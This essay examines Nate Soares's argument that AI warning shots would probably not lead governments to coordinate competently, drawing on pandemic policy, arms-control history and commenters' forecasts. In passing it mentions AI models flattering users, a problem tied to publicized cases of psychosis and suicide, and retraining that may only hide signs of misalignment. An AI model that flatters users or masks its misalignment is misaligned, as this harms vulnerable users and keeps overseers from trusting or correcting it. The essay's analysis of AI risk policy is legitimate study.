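# Nate Soares's argument that AI warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much

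## The October 2022 post and the steps of its argument

In discussions of AI safety, a warning shot is an alarming event involving AI that falls short of irreversible catastrophe and could convince people that worse is coming. Many people who worry about advanced AI have counted on a bad enough warning shot to make governments act, even if abstract arguments don't. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued against relying on this in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He took his evidence from the response to COVID-19.

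In 2022, MIRI's leading researchers expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, before anyone had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They thought the result would probably kill everyone. Soares had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 77 percent, and thought even that was a bit low. Most of all, they wanted more time. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, imagined a world with a 10 percent chance of survival, and guessed that the chance would rise to 55 percent if people had fifteen years to work on AGI systems before anyone could destroy the world with one. Governments seem to be the only ones who could impose such a delay, so much depended on whether they would come to support it. Soares attacked the hope that "people will wake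 up as the cliff-edge comes more clearly into view".

### Warning shots, fire alarms and focusing events

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" loosely. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference page on the effective altruism (EA) movement's discussion site, defines it as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under this definition, a near miss in which nobody dies is not a warning shot. Neither is a disaster that leaves everyone unmoved, so the definition assumes that warning shots raise concern. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible 'AI Safety warning shot' scenarios?*, also defined the term by its effect. He was looking for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people in government and AI research who were dismissive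 of existential risk from AI. One reply objected that this standard was very high and that COVID-19 would probably not meet it for pandemics.

A warning shot *could* convince people, but it might not, because people can read the same near miss in opposite ways. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* gives the Cold War as an example. Some people see the times when commanders almost ordered nuclear attacks as proof of the danger. Others conclude that the danger was never so great, because nobody has bombed a city with a nuclear weapon since the Second World War.

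In this literature, a fire alarm differs from a warning shot. The term comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017). It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky attributes this more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so it becomes socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no fire alarm,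 because people could dispute every sign of its approach. A warning shot can therefore come without a fire alarm, because an incident may frighten many officials individually while each still waits to see what the others do.

Political scientists have a third term, the focusing event. *During Disaster* (2021) traces it to John Kingdon, who observed that problems often need a push, such as a crisis or disaster, before people in government attend to them. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, meaning sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a public problem and often press for solutions. The term refers to this attention, whether or not new policy follows. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls COVID-19 a prime example of a massive global focusing event,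 and one that brought a flood of misinformation and political polarization.

We can ask whether an AI warning shot will happen, whether people will react, and whether the reaction will be enough. Soares's argument is about the third question. For MIRI's purposes, only competent coordination is enough, meaning binding action by the leading states that actually holds back dangerous AI development. Inquiries, statements and reporting rules fall short of that.

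### A practice run for AI

In early 2021, a year into the pandemic, Soares was advising effective altruists to do everything they could to make government sane about biological risk. Many of them work on pandemics or AI, and he told them that dealing with pandemics was practice for dealing with AI. His test case was gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. He said that if they could not get the world to coordinate on a ban after a pandemic like this one, they would not get coordination on AI. By his own account, he chose this test before he knew the result, which makes his argument somewhat stronger than if he had picked a failure afterwards to support it.

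The October 2022 post reports the result. Its reasoning comes to this:

1. COVID-19 was a very strong warning about pandemics.
2. A ban on gain-of-function research was a small request, and only weak interests stood against it.
3. Governments did almost nothing, despite real effort by people who wanted them to act.
4. AI is a much harder case, because large profits push development forward and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
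5. So an AI warning shot would probably not produce competent coordination.

Soares cites trillions of dollars in damage and tens of millions of deaths to show how strong the warning was. He does not say that a laboratory caused the pandemic, and his argument doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares later explained why in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that even a remote chance that risky research had just killed millions of people should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest kind. One reader of the 2022 post objected that officials believed the virus had come from animals, so they never thought there had been a warning shot. Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too. He added that the mental step from "maybe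 a lab leak" to "a lab leak" is far shorter than the step from an early AI accident to a superintelligence that kills everyone.

Soares presents the ban as a small request because public money often funds the laboratories and hardly anyone profits from the research. He describes its supporters as about half a dozen researchers who find it cool and think it might help. He allows that people who understand biological risk might name a better target than this ban, but says the world was nowhere near coordinating on that either.

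Soares gives the least support for his claim that governments did almost nothing. He writes of "valiant effort" without naming any campaigns, and readers on the EA Forum promptly asked what anyone had tried. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of alarming events in the history of technology, records that the suspicion of a lab leak led to some efforts at a ban but "no significant policy changes". However, it cites Soares's post for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

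Soares attributes the difference between the two cases partly to money and partly to clarity. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* defended him by quoting an image from Yudkowsky that combines the two. In this image, AI, unlike nuclear bombs, pours out gold until someone turns the flow up past a threshold nobody could predict, and then it ignites the atmosphere. Yudkowsky means that each increase in capability is profitable until one is lethal, and nobody knows which one that will be. He and Soares also expect that the damage won't grow in step with the danger, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

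Soares argues from the easier case to the harder one, like inferring that someone who cannot lift twenty kilos will not lift fifty. To apply this reasoning to governments, he has to assume that "harder" means roughly the same thing for pandemics as for AI, and that a government that fails at one task is for that reason likelier to fail at the other.

### Two replies, and the question about 2041

Soares reports two counter-arguments he had heard in conversation. One is that the government interventions AI requires may be neither large nor precise. He says he doesn't really understand this view, and offers two guesses at it. The first is that AI will go well by default, and governments need only refrain from using antitrust law to break up a company that is about to succeed at alignment. The second is that AI will go well as long as no authoritarian regime builds it first, and governments are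 good at working against authoritarian regimes. He doubts he could pass an "ideological Turing test" here, meaning he doubts he could describe the view well enough for its holders to think he shared it.

That admission does not answer the counter-argument. A commenter named Mau offered a version of it that Soares had not considered. Mau argued that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few countries, so a few governments acting together could shape what happens with AI everywhere, at least for a time, without global agreement. This would be considerably easier to achieve, but it would still require those governments to act well.

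The other counter-argument is that the effective altruists giving advice were inexperienced. They had begun to work on pandemic policy only a few years before COVID-19, and they were young and little known among the many people advising governments. In twenty years the same people would hold senior posts. If their inexperience explains the failure, the failure is weak evidence of how governments will treat better-placed advisers later.

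Soares has some sympathy with this, though he doubts that sane advisers make much difference, and he says he would love a test of it as decisive as the one COVID-19 gave. His main answer puts the burden of proof on the optimist. He allows that someone can consistently say AI never needed government support, but anyone who says that it does, and that governments will behave more reasonably after a warning shot, must explain why the voices of reason should be "so much louder and more effectual in 2041 than they were in 2021". He adds that any such explanation must overcome the usual suspicion of people who predict that their own political party will become popular, take power and do what they like.

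The reply about the advisers' seniority depends on a long wait, and Soares states it for the case in which AI "hits in 20 years". If dangerous AI arrives in eight years, the advisers will have had only eight years to become more senior.

### What Soares does not claim

The title is hedged with "probably" and "much", and Soares does not make the stronger claims that no warning shot will come or that nobody would react to one. He had elsewhere doubted that one would come, because he thought an AI able to do trillions of dollars of damage would be very nearly able to wipe out humanity, which leaves only a narrow range for a disaster that people survive. In the argument from COVID-19, however, he assumes that a warning shot happens and considers what would follow. People reacted to COVID-19 on an enormous scale, but they did not stop the research that he thinks could cause the next pandemic.

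Soares also doesn't call government help worthless. The commenter who defended him on the EA Forum argued that COVID-19 doesn't prove governments never do anything right, but that it was a rare chance to test whether effective altruists can make a government perform far better than before, and it went badly. Small improvements might still help, and unprecedented things sometimes happen, but in the commenter's view a plan is better if it doesn't depend on them. The commenter also explained that Soares considers AGI harder than anything governments have managed, including the good parts of their response to nuclear weapons and the Y2K computer bug. If that reading of Soares is right, much of his pessimism comes from a prior judgement about how hard the AI problem is, and COVID-19 matters less to his argument than the post suggests. Someone who thinks the problem is easier could accept everything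 he says about the pandemic and still expect governments to cope.

### The law of continued failure

Soares ends the post by pointing to two other texts that try to explain why a shock should do so little. One is a passage in Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms about what he calls the law of continued failure. According to this law, a country incompetent enough to use a nine-digit number, stored in plain text, as the password to everyone's bank account is also too incompetent to fix the system after thieves expose a hundred million of the numbers. A civilization able to respond well to the theft would not have set up the system in the first place.

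The reasoning behind the law is that people who make many mistakes at once do not recognize them as mistakes. Fear may make them want to do better, but they still do not know which of their beliefs to drop. Yudkowsky had also seen something similar on a smaller scale in MIRI's early, poorer days, when people who had given money the previous year tended to give again, while people who had planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give next year.

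Soares allows an exception for systems that already do most of the important things right and fail in only one or two steps. He and Yudkowsky later gave the example of the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven missions that later set out to land on the Moon did so. The shock was enough because NASA had already been close to succeeding.

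The evidence for this law is rather thin, since it consists of a thought experiment and a memory of fundraising. But the law suggests that whether a warning shot would help depends on how far a government already is from handling AI well. If the government has competent people and a sensible plan but no political will, a fright may supply the will. If it lacks all three, the law predicts that it will keep handling AI badly.

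### How a shock could make things worse

The other text is a set of comments by Bensinger, who was gloomier than Soares about the effects of a warning shot. He defined a warning shot as an event in which people widely perceive AI to have caused great destruction, about as suddenly as the September 11 attacks and with at least a tenth of the shock and deaths. This definition excludes most of what other people call AI warning shots. He gave a 12 percent chance that one would ever happen, and a 6 percent chance that one would happen more than six years before AGI either destroys or saves the world.

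Bensinger then supposed that AGI was due in 2050, with a 1 percent chance of going well, and that a warning shot came in 2023. He gave an 85 percent chance that the warning shot would have no major effect, 12 percent that it would make the situation a lot worse and 3 percent that it would make it a lot better. He warned that all these numbers were unstable guesses. Like Soares, he thought a warning shot probably wouldn't change much, but by his estimates a major effect was four times as likely to be harmful as helpful.

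His main reason is that a good outcome requires people to get many things right at once, while a disaster changes at best one of them, the level of fear. Frightened governments would base their rules on whatever poor understanding they already had, and bad rules are hard to remove. The strictest rules would probably apply to the countries and companies that were already the most careful. Researchers who resented the rules might turn against AI safety altogether. Or a government might take over the work itself, which Bensinger thought more likely to end badly than leaving it where it was.

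A warning shot could also convince everyone that AI is powerful and important, and that they should invest far more in it. This is the most awkward possibility for anyone who hopes for a fright, because people would understand the warning but draw the opposite conclusion from it. A list of terms compiled by AI Impacts includes a similar idea, the "Sputnik moment", which is an event that makes a country feel it must act, especially because a rival has some technology that it lacks. A commenter on Soares's post, jacob_cannell, thought the atomic bomb was the right precedent. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that the weapon was feasible and, after recruiting Einstein, got Western governments to listen, but they built it as fast as they could instead of negotiating a ban.

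Bensinger could imagine a warning shot helping if it were a purely accidental disaster with some narrow AI system, twenty to forty years before AGI. Such a disaster might let serious technical people talk about frightening outcomes and slow the field by perhaps five years. He did not expect this, partly because he doubted that AGI was still twenty years away. He had more hope for something like an excellent alignment podcast that became popular among AI researchers, because hours of good explanation, unlike a disaster, can convey a whole way of thinking about the problem.

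By 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky were urging governments to halt the development of frontier AI, and they saw a more practical use for warning shots. They cited the American invasion of Iraq. The September 11 attacks had little to do with Iraq, but some officials in Washington already wanted to topple its government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people who wanted a ban were already in place in governments around the world.

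## Whether pandemic policy predicts AI policy

Soares's premise that governments had failed the easier test of banning gain-of-function research was mostly true in October 2022, but the United States has since moved considerably closer to a ban.

### Gain-of-function research up to 2022

Scientists were already arguing about these experiments in 2012, when two teams published papers that described altering the bird flu virus H5N1 until it spread through the air between ferrets. Doctors had recorded few human cases of H5N1, but around half of those patients died. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts how a federal advisory board first opposed publishing the exact mutations, then changed its mind. In 2014 the Obama administration paused funding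 for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. In 2017, Reason (2025) reports, the first Trump administration allowed funding to resume if a health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments.

Even the pause had gaps. In mid-2016, while it was in force, an NIH committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the committee discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then let it proceed without deeper checks.

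In a comment on Soares's LessWrong post, Vaniver recalled a Senate bill from 2021, after the pandemic began, that would have made the earlier pause on gain-of-function research permanent. It would also have cut off federal money to any institution that did such research, which comes close to a real ban. As far as Vaniver could tell, the bill stalled. In October 2022, the United States therefore restricted this research less than it had in 2015, before COVID-19, so "approximately nothing" was a fair description of progress toward a ban.

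Soares's argument was less fair to pandemic policy as a whole. One reply on the EA Forum said that President Biden had put $30 billion for pandemic preparedness into his Build Back Better plan, but that the money dropped out as the plan shrank into the Inflation Reduction Act. The writer thought the people lobbying for preparedness had enough connections to get the money onto the agenda, but not enough power to defend it. The writer of another reply pointed to smaller sums, of perhaps half a billion and two billion dollars, that seemed to have survived or to be still under discussion, and thought they would count as a significant win. Someone who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic had come away with the opposite impression from Soares's. Influencing the government there had felt easy to them, and they were disappointed that so few people were trying.

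It's also unclear how hard anyone had pushed for the ban. A LessWrong commenter, mic, doubted that effective altruists had put much work into it. Vaniver replied that this would also be bad news, because if such an obvious policy wasn't worth attempting, the prospects for AI policy looked even worse. That reply seems only partly right, because if few people tried, the failure is some evidence of how effective altruists judged their chances but little evidence of how a government responds to a determined campaign.

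### From new rules to a funding ban

The pandemic and worries about US-funded work in Wuhan prompted the White House to tighten its rules for risky pathogen studies in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the rules an A minus but complained that the public would learn little about the research under review.

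These rules did not last. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's version of the 2024 rules and barred new applications for such work. The following month NIH ended support for it in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 suspended projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

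The lasting policy took another fourteen months. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for experiments that are meant to produce any of seven results, or run a substantial risk of doing so, if they could also seriously harm society. The seven results include making a pathogen more transmissible and reviving an extinct one. A single independent body reviews borderline proposals, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

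However, the policy is a condition on federal money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by US entities would take a statute, and an interagency group is left to explore privately funded work. Congress has been slow to pass one. A bill by Senator Rand Paul would set up a board to oversee risky research, a much milder measure than a ban. A Senate committee passed it 8 to 1 in the previous Congress, but it never reached the floor. The committee passed it again in July 2025, by 11 to 2, according to Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The American Institute of Physics's legislative tracker lists no later step. Without a statute, a future president could drop Trump's policy as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

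The new system was also slow to start. Agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to publish their guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until NIH had its own rules, and in September they were still on hold. By December 2026, only the simplest part, the 2025 suspension, had clearly taken effect.

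So "approximately nothing" no longer describes the United States' response, though it still roughly describes progress toward the global ban that Soares had in mind. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is a binding treaty, but it covers matters such as sharing pathogen samples and medical supplies, has no means of enforcement, and does not include the United States. One government's restrictions on its own grants fall well short of binding action by the leading states.

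The American ban came about after opponents of the research won an election, which doesn't fit Soares's account very well, or that of his critics. Effective altruists didn't get it by becoming senior advisers. Another commenter, Roko, had thought that proof of a laboratory origin would lead to significant action, but nobody proved it. Several federal agencies came to favor a laboratory origin, but only with low or moderate confidence. Soares had told his readers to be suspicious of anyone who expects their own party to take power and enact their wishes. That is sound general advice, but in this case such an expectation would have been more or less right. The suspension came a little over five years after the start of the pandemic. One EA Forum commenter had said that activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform, so this was not slow by the standards of politics, though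 it could be far too slow for AI.

It is less clear that the ban is a competent response. Lipsitch, who wanted tighter control, told reporters that the 2026 policy could turn out either too permissive or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objected that it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. The work that Soares thought more useful still lacked attention, and the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's capacity for biodefense. This looks more like what Bensinger feared, that frightened governments would write poor rules and apply them to the most careful laboratories first, than like no response at all.

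### Failing at the easier task

Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known objection to Soares's inference from pandemics to AI, in the top-rated comment on Soares's post. He wrote that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is harder, because governments are big, diverse and "crazy". COVID-19 is also only one example, so he thought there was some hope, perhaps 10 percent, that governments would behave sanely about AGI. He said the objection would be much more convincing if people could find cases of governments doing well at something harder than COVID-19, and he and other readers began to propose some.

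Nuclear non-proliferation is probably the best of them. The warning was very strong, since two cities had been destroyed and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had nearly led to war. Many states had reason to want the bomb, but only nine have it today. Mau, the commenter who had raised the chip supply chain, argued that this must have been much harder to achieve than a ban on gain-of-function research, because far more people would want nuclear weapons if nobody intervened. LawrenceC, another commenter, agreed that it was probably harder, but said it worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller states that depended on them for protection. The two powers did not give up their own weapons. The equivalent for AI would be the leading states stopping everyone else while they continue their own development, which doesn't help if their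 own systems are the danger.

The First World War was the warning for chemical weapons. Some people wanted to keep them. The New Atlantis describes American chemists calling gas the most humane weapon of war, and their professional society lobbied successfully against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against its use. But LawrenceC pointed out that gas had not broken the stalemate in the trenches, and the major powers lost little by renouncing it. Mau added that countries have since destroyed most of the world's stockpiles under verification. A treaty against possessing the weapons came into force only in 1997.

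Kokotajlo's own comparison, biological weapons, is less encouraging. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969 under political pressure, without a biological disaster to prompt him, and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built a huge program.

In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and since then they have phased out about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. No sudden catastrophe had killed anyone, but by then DuPont, a leading producer, had substitutes it could sell at a profit, so it had gone from being the strongest opponent of a ban to supporting one.

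The other two cases aren't bans. Y2K was a flaw in how computers stored dates, and engineers knew exactly when it would strike. Nobody wanted to keep the bug, and without a disaster to prompt them, governments and companies repaired enough systems that little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, and nobody in American politics sided with the attackers. The government acted fast and on an enormous scale, including new programs against bioterrorism and the invasion of Iraq. An EA Forum commenter who cited both cases claimed only that such actions were "sensible or at least strong", and "strong" is the safer description of the response to September 11.

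Nuclear accidents show that similar shocks can lead to different results. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 spread fallout across Europe, states adopted two binding conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating, the highest there is, but produced a non-binding action plan. In 1986 there was an obvious gap to fill, because no rule had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted. Even so, the conventions only require states to report accidents and help one another, and don't stop anyone from building reactors.

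### Whether the ease of a ban depends on who wants the thing

Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, recalled that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg had once looked into past bans and concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. The examples Sotala remembered were chemical weapons, CFCs and human cloning. This is weak evidence, because it is a recollection of someone else's findings, but it fits most of the cases above. The exception is non-proliferation, where the two strongest powers wanted to keep others from having the weapon.

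Gain-of-function research doesn't fit the rule easily, because if Soares was right that only half a dozen researchers cared for it, a ban should have been easy, and it wasn't. The rule could still hold if more people wanted the research than Soares thought, and there is good evidence that they did. In 2012 the head of NIH and Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious-disease institute, both supported publishing the ferret experiments, and many virologists believed that such work helps people prepare vaccines and spot dangerous strains early. But then the pandemic test was harder than Soares supposed, and we learn less about governments from their failing it. Some people also think that a ban would be a mistake, and in their view a government that declined to pass one did not fail.

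Sandberg's rule still suggests that AI will be hard to stop, because many people want AI and the companies making it, unlike the CFC makers, have no harmless substitute to sell. LawrenceC reached much the same conclusion from the historical cases, arguing that AI is harder than any problem countries have really solved through international coordination. So the rule supports Soares's conclusion even though it weakens his evidence.

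Governments failed in a different way in Jacob Cannell's precedent, the atomic bomb. They listened to the scientists and then raced to build the weapon. Cannell thought that people worried about AI had so far failed to convince most of the highest-status experts, and that "perhaps that's good", because the predictable reaction would be to speed the technology up. Another commenter, quanticle, made a similar point in response to LawrenceC, who was hopeful partly because the US government took AI more seriously than COVID-19, as a matter of national security. A government that takes AI seriously because of China may want to develop it before China does.

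Speeding up work on the bomb was also attractive because a country could build it and survive. If Soares is right about misaligned AI, the winner of a race would die with everyone else. Leaders who understood that would have no reason to race. But leaders might learn from a warning shot only that AI is powerful, as Bensinger feared.

### How much one failure proves

Vaniver granted that "they can't do easy things, so they can't do hard things" is not a valid deduction, but thought it holds probabilistically, since failing at something that seems easy is surely evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau agreed that it is some evidence, but said this is a much weaker claim than Vaniver's earlier one, that policy probably can't deliver the wins needed on AI.

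Some invented numbers show how both can be right. Suppose that before the pandemic you gave a 30 percent chance that governments would coordinate competently on AI after a warning shot. Suppose also that governments able to do this would still have had a 50 percent chance of failing on gain-of-function research, because governments are uneven, while governments unable to do it would have had a 90 percent chance of failing. Then Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

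P(coordinate | failure) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 19 percent.

The failure should make you noticeably more pessimistic, as Vaniver says, but most of the pessimism was there before the pandemic. How much more pessimistic depends on how closely the ability to handle pandemics is related to the ability to handle AI. If you agree with Kokotajlo that they have little to do with each other, you might raise the 50 percent to 80, which gives an answer of about 28 percent, hardly any change. If you think a government fit to handle AI would almost never have failed on something as simple as gain-of-function research, you might lower the 50 percent to 10, which gives an answer below 5 percent.

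The American funding ban should move the estimate back up a little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a late and partial ban like this had a 40 percent chance of following the early failure if governments would coordinate on AI, and a 30 percent chance if they wouldn't. The estimate then rises from 19 percent to about 24 percent.

Bensinger's reply on the EA Forum implies a far lower starting figure because, as he reads Soares, governments would have to perform better on AI than any government ever has. Non-proliferation and Y2K are then irrelevant, since even repeating those successes would not be enough. Someone who starts at 2 percent for this reason drops to about 1 percent after the pandemic, and would have been almost as pessimistic without it.

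## Whether a warning shot has to move governments

Soares judges a warning shot by whether it leads governments to act competently. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, commented on Soares's post that this was an implicit assumption, and that he usually thought of warning shots differently. Even if Soares is right about what happened after COVID-19, warning shots could still matter a great deal if they can make AI safer through the companies that build it, or through government action much smaller than a global ban.

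### Changing the companies

Shah thought a warning shot would make it clear that the risk is real, so more people would work on alignment and it would be easier to persuade AGI companies to use particular alignment techniques. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was unsure whether a warning shot would ever happen. He had always mainly hoped that one would change companies already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and he wasn't counting on it to win government policies.

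Much of what went wrong with pandemic policy wouldn't matter here. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and their chief executives can move staff between projects without asking a legislature. Thomas Larsen, another commenter, agreed with Soares about governments, but thought AI researchers were more important and probably much easier to influence. He expected a warning shot to make most capabilities researchers think about how their own models might fail and take the worries of people like Soares a lot more seriously.

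But if an accident frightens one company into spending two years on safety, its competitors can use those two years to overtake it. The companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but they would need some way to trust one another. The obvious way is a law that binds them all, so this route still depends partly on governments.

Yudkowsky and Soares later also argued, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a frightened company wouldn't know what to fix. The Federal Aviation Administration investigates every plane crash in such detail that it can keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. But when an AI model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Their example is flattery, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after highly publicized cases of psychosis and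 suicide among users.

Shah had already conceded that a warning shot was unlikely to substitute for a technical approach to alignment. How much a frightened company could achieve therefore depends on how hard alignment is. The company could assign more people to the problem and take more care, which could be enough if that is mostly what the problem needs. But if nobody knows how to solve it, the extra people may only get better at hiding the symptoms of misalignment.

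### Asking less of governments

LawrenceC reported that people in AI policy were hopeful mainly because they wanted governments to do things governments already knew how to do. The United States was already spending heavily on AI research and imposing sanctions on China, and many senators wanted to break up the large technology companies. The European Union's internet rules already influenced the rest of the world, and its AI rules probably would too. LawrenceC thought it might be easier to push such measures further than to stop the government from giving a researcher $600,000 for gain-of-function work, because governments tend to keep doing what they already do.

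The chip supply chain, which Mau thought gave a few governments power over AI everywhere, is probably the best example. In 2022, only one Dutch company made the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company made most of those chips. On 7 October 2022, the day after Soares published his post, and without an AI disaster or a worldwide agreement, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

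However, the export controls were meant to keep China behind, and they did nothing to slow American companies. Governments may use a familiar measure for a purpose that doesn't help. Mau guessed that an obvious warning shot would give both the United States and China strong reasons to discourage risky AI. That would solve this problem, but only if both governments recognized the danger in their own projects.

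People who worry about AI also disagree about which familiar measures would help. ChristianKl objected that breaking up technology companies was exactly the wrong move because it would intensify the race between them. If they all merged, the combined company would probably reach AGI first, and with less fear of rivals it could spend more on safety. LawrenceC answered that some AI policy people he had met thought a breakup was a terrible idea, while others thought it would still be necessary.

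Some academics had told LawrenceC that almost any harsh regulation would be enough, so governments wouldn't need to be precise. He guessed that they believed heavy rules would drive away investors, who pay for AI research because they expect enormous profits. They must also believe, he thought, that governments would be much less effective at replacing the lost research, and that nobody outside the United States and Britain was close enough to carry on instead. LawrenceC didn't find this very plausible. He also pointed out that the US government certainly believed in Chinese competition, and would be reluctant to hinder research it thought it needed.

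Limited government action looks fairly likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But a company that can't release a system can still build it and use it internally, so such a restriction could happen without the delay that MIRI wanted.

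### What a shock can and can't supply

Other people think a shock can move governments if someone has done the groundwork. They often draw on John Kingdon, whose work also lies behind the idea of focusing events. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently of one another:

- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials and the public see as needing action.
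- The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, often years before anyone in power takes an interest.
- The politics stream contains the public mood, elections, pressure groups and changes in who holds office.

New policy becomes likely when the three come together. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it is usually short.

A shock acts mainly on the problem stream, by turning a theoretical risk into something that has happened. It may also change the public mood. But people still have to draft a treaty, work out how to check that countries are obeying it, and get sympathetic politicians into office, and attention will probably fade before anyone can do these things from scratch.

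Gain-of-function research fits this account fairly well. COVID-19 supplied the problem in 2020, and a proposal was available by 2021, when the Senate bill revived the earlier pause. The political stream was missing until 2025, when an administration hostile to the research took office and restricted it within months. If this is right, the failure Soares recorded in 2022 came before all the streams were in place. That makes it weaker evidence about AI, but it also means that governments might not act on a warning shot until a receptive administration takes office, which could take years.

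Kingdon's model is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because after any failure one can find a stream that was missing. The model also doesn't imply that the resulting policy will be good. When a window opens, the ready proposal may come from whoever is best organized, and for AI that could be the companies building it or officials who want it built faster.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to the hope that a disaster will arrive like cavalry and win the argument for them. They think the effect of a warning shot will be proportional to the work people have done beforehand. In 2026 others in the AI safety community began to plan that work. They proposed channels for whistleblowers, draft policies, relationships with officials and a plan for the first 72 hours, when the first plausible explanation of an event tends to stick. Looking at disasters from Three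 Mile Island to COVID-19, they concluded that international agreements tend to follow when:

- suitable institutions already exist
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- leaders have political reasons to act
- someone has a solution ready

AI does badly on most of these. Preparation is also risky, because people who have planned for a warning shot may be tempted to treat every ambiguous incident as one until others stop listening.

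### Two estimates from 2022

Two of the commenters on Soares's post put numbers on the whole sequence. Both wrote quickly and described their numbers as rough. Larsen gave less than a 10 percent chance that a warning shot would happen, about 80 percent that civilization would then put more resources into alignment and be more cautious about capabilities, and about 70 percent that this would be enough to build aligned AGI in time:

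less than 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = less than 5.6 percent.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made his estimate before reading Larsen's. He assumed that the world was heading for doom and considered whether warning shots would change that. He gave 75 percent that at least one would happen, 50 percent that the alignment community would have a good plan for reacting, 35 percent that it would have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and 5 percent that the plan would then make the difference:

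0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66 percent.

Lifland said this was pretty high for a way of making a difference to AI risk.

Most of the disagreement doesn't show in the totals. Soares's argument is about what happens after a warning shot. Given one, Larsen's estimated chance of success is 56 percent and Lifland's is about 0.9 percent. Larsen therefore disagrees with Soares much more than his total suggests. Lifland's numbers fit the title of Soares's post quite well.

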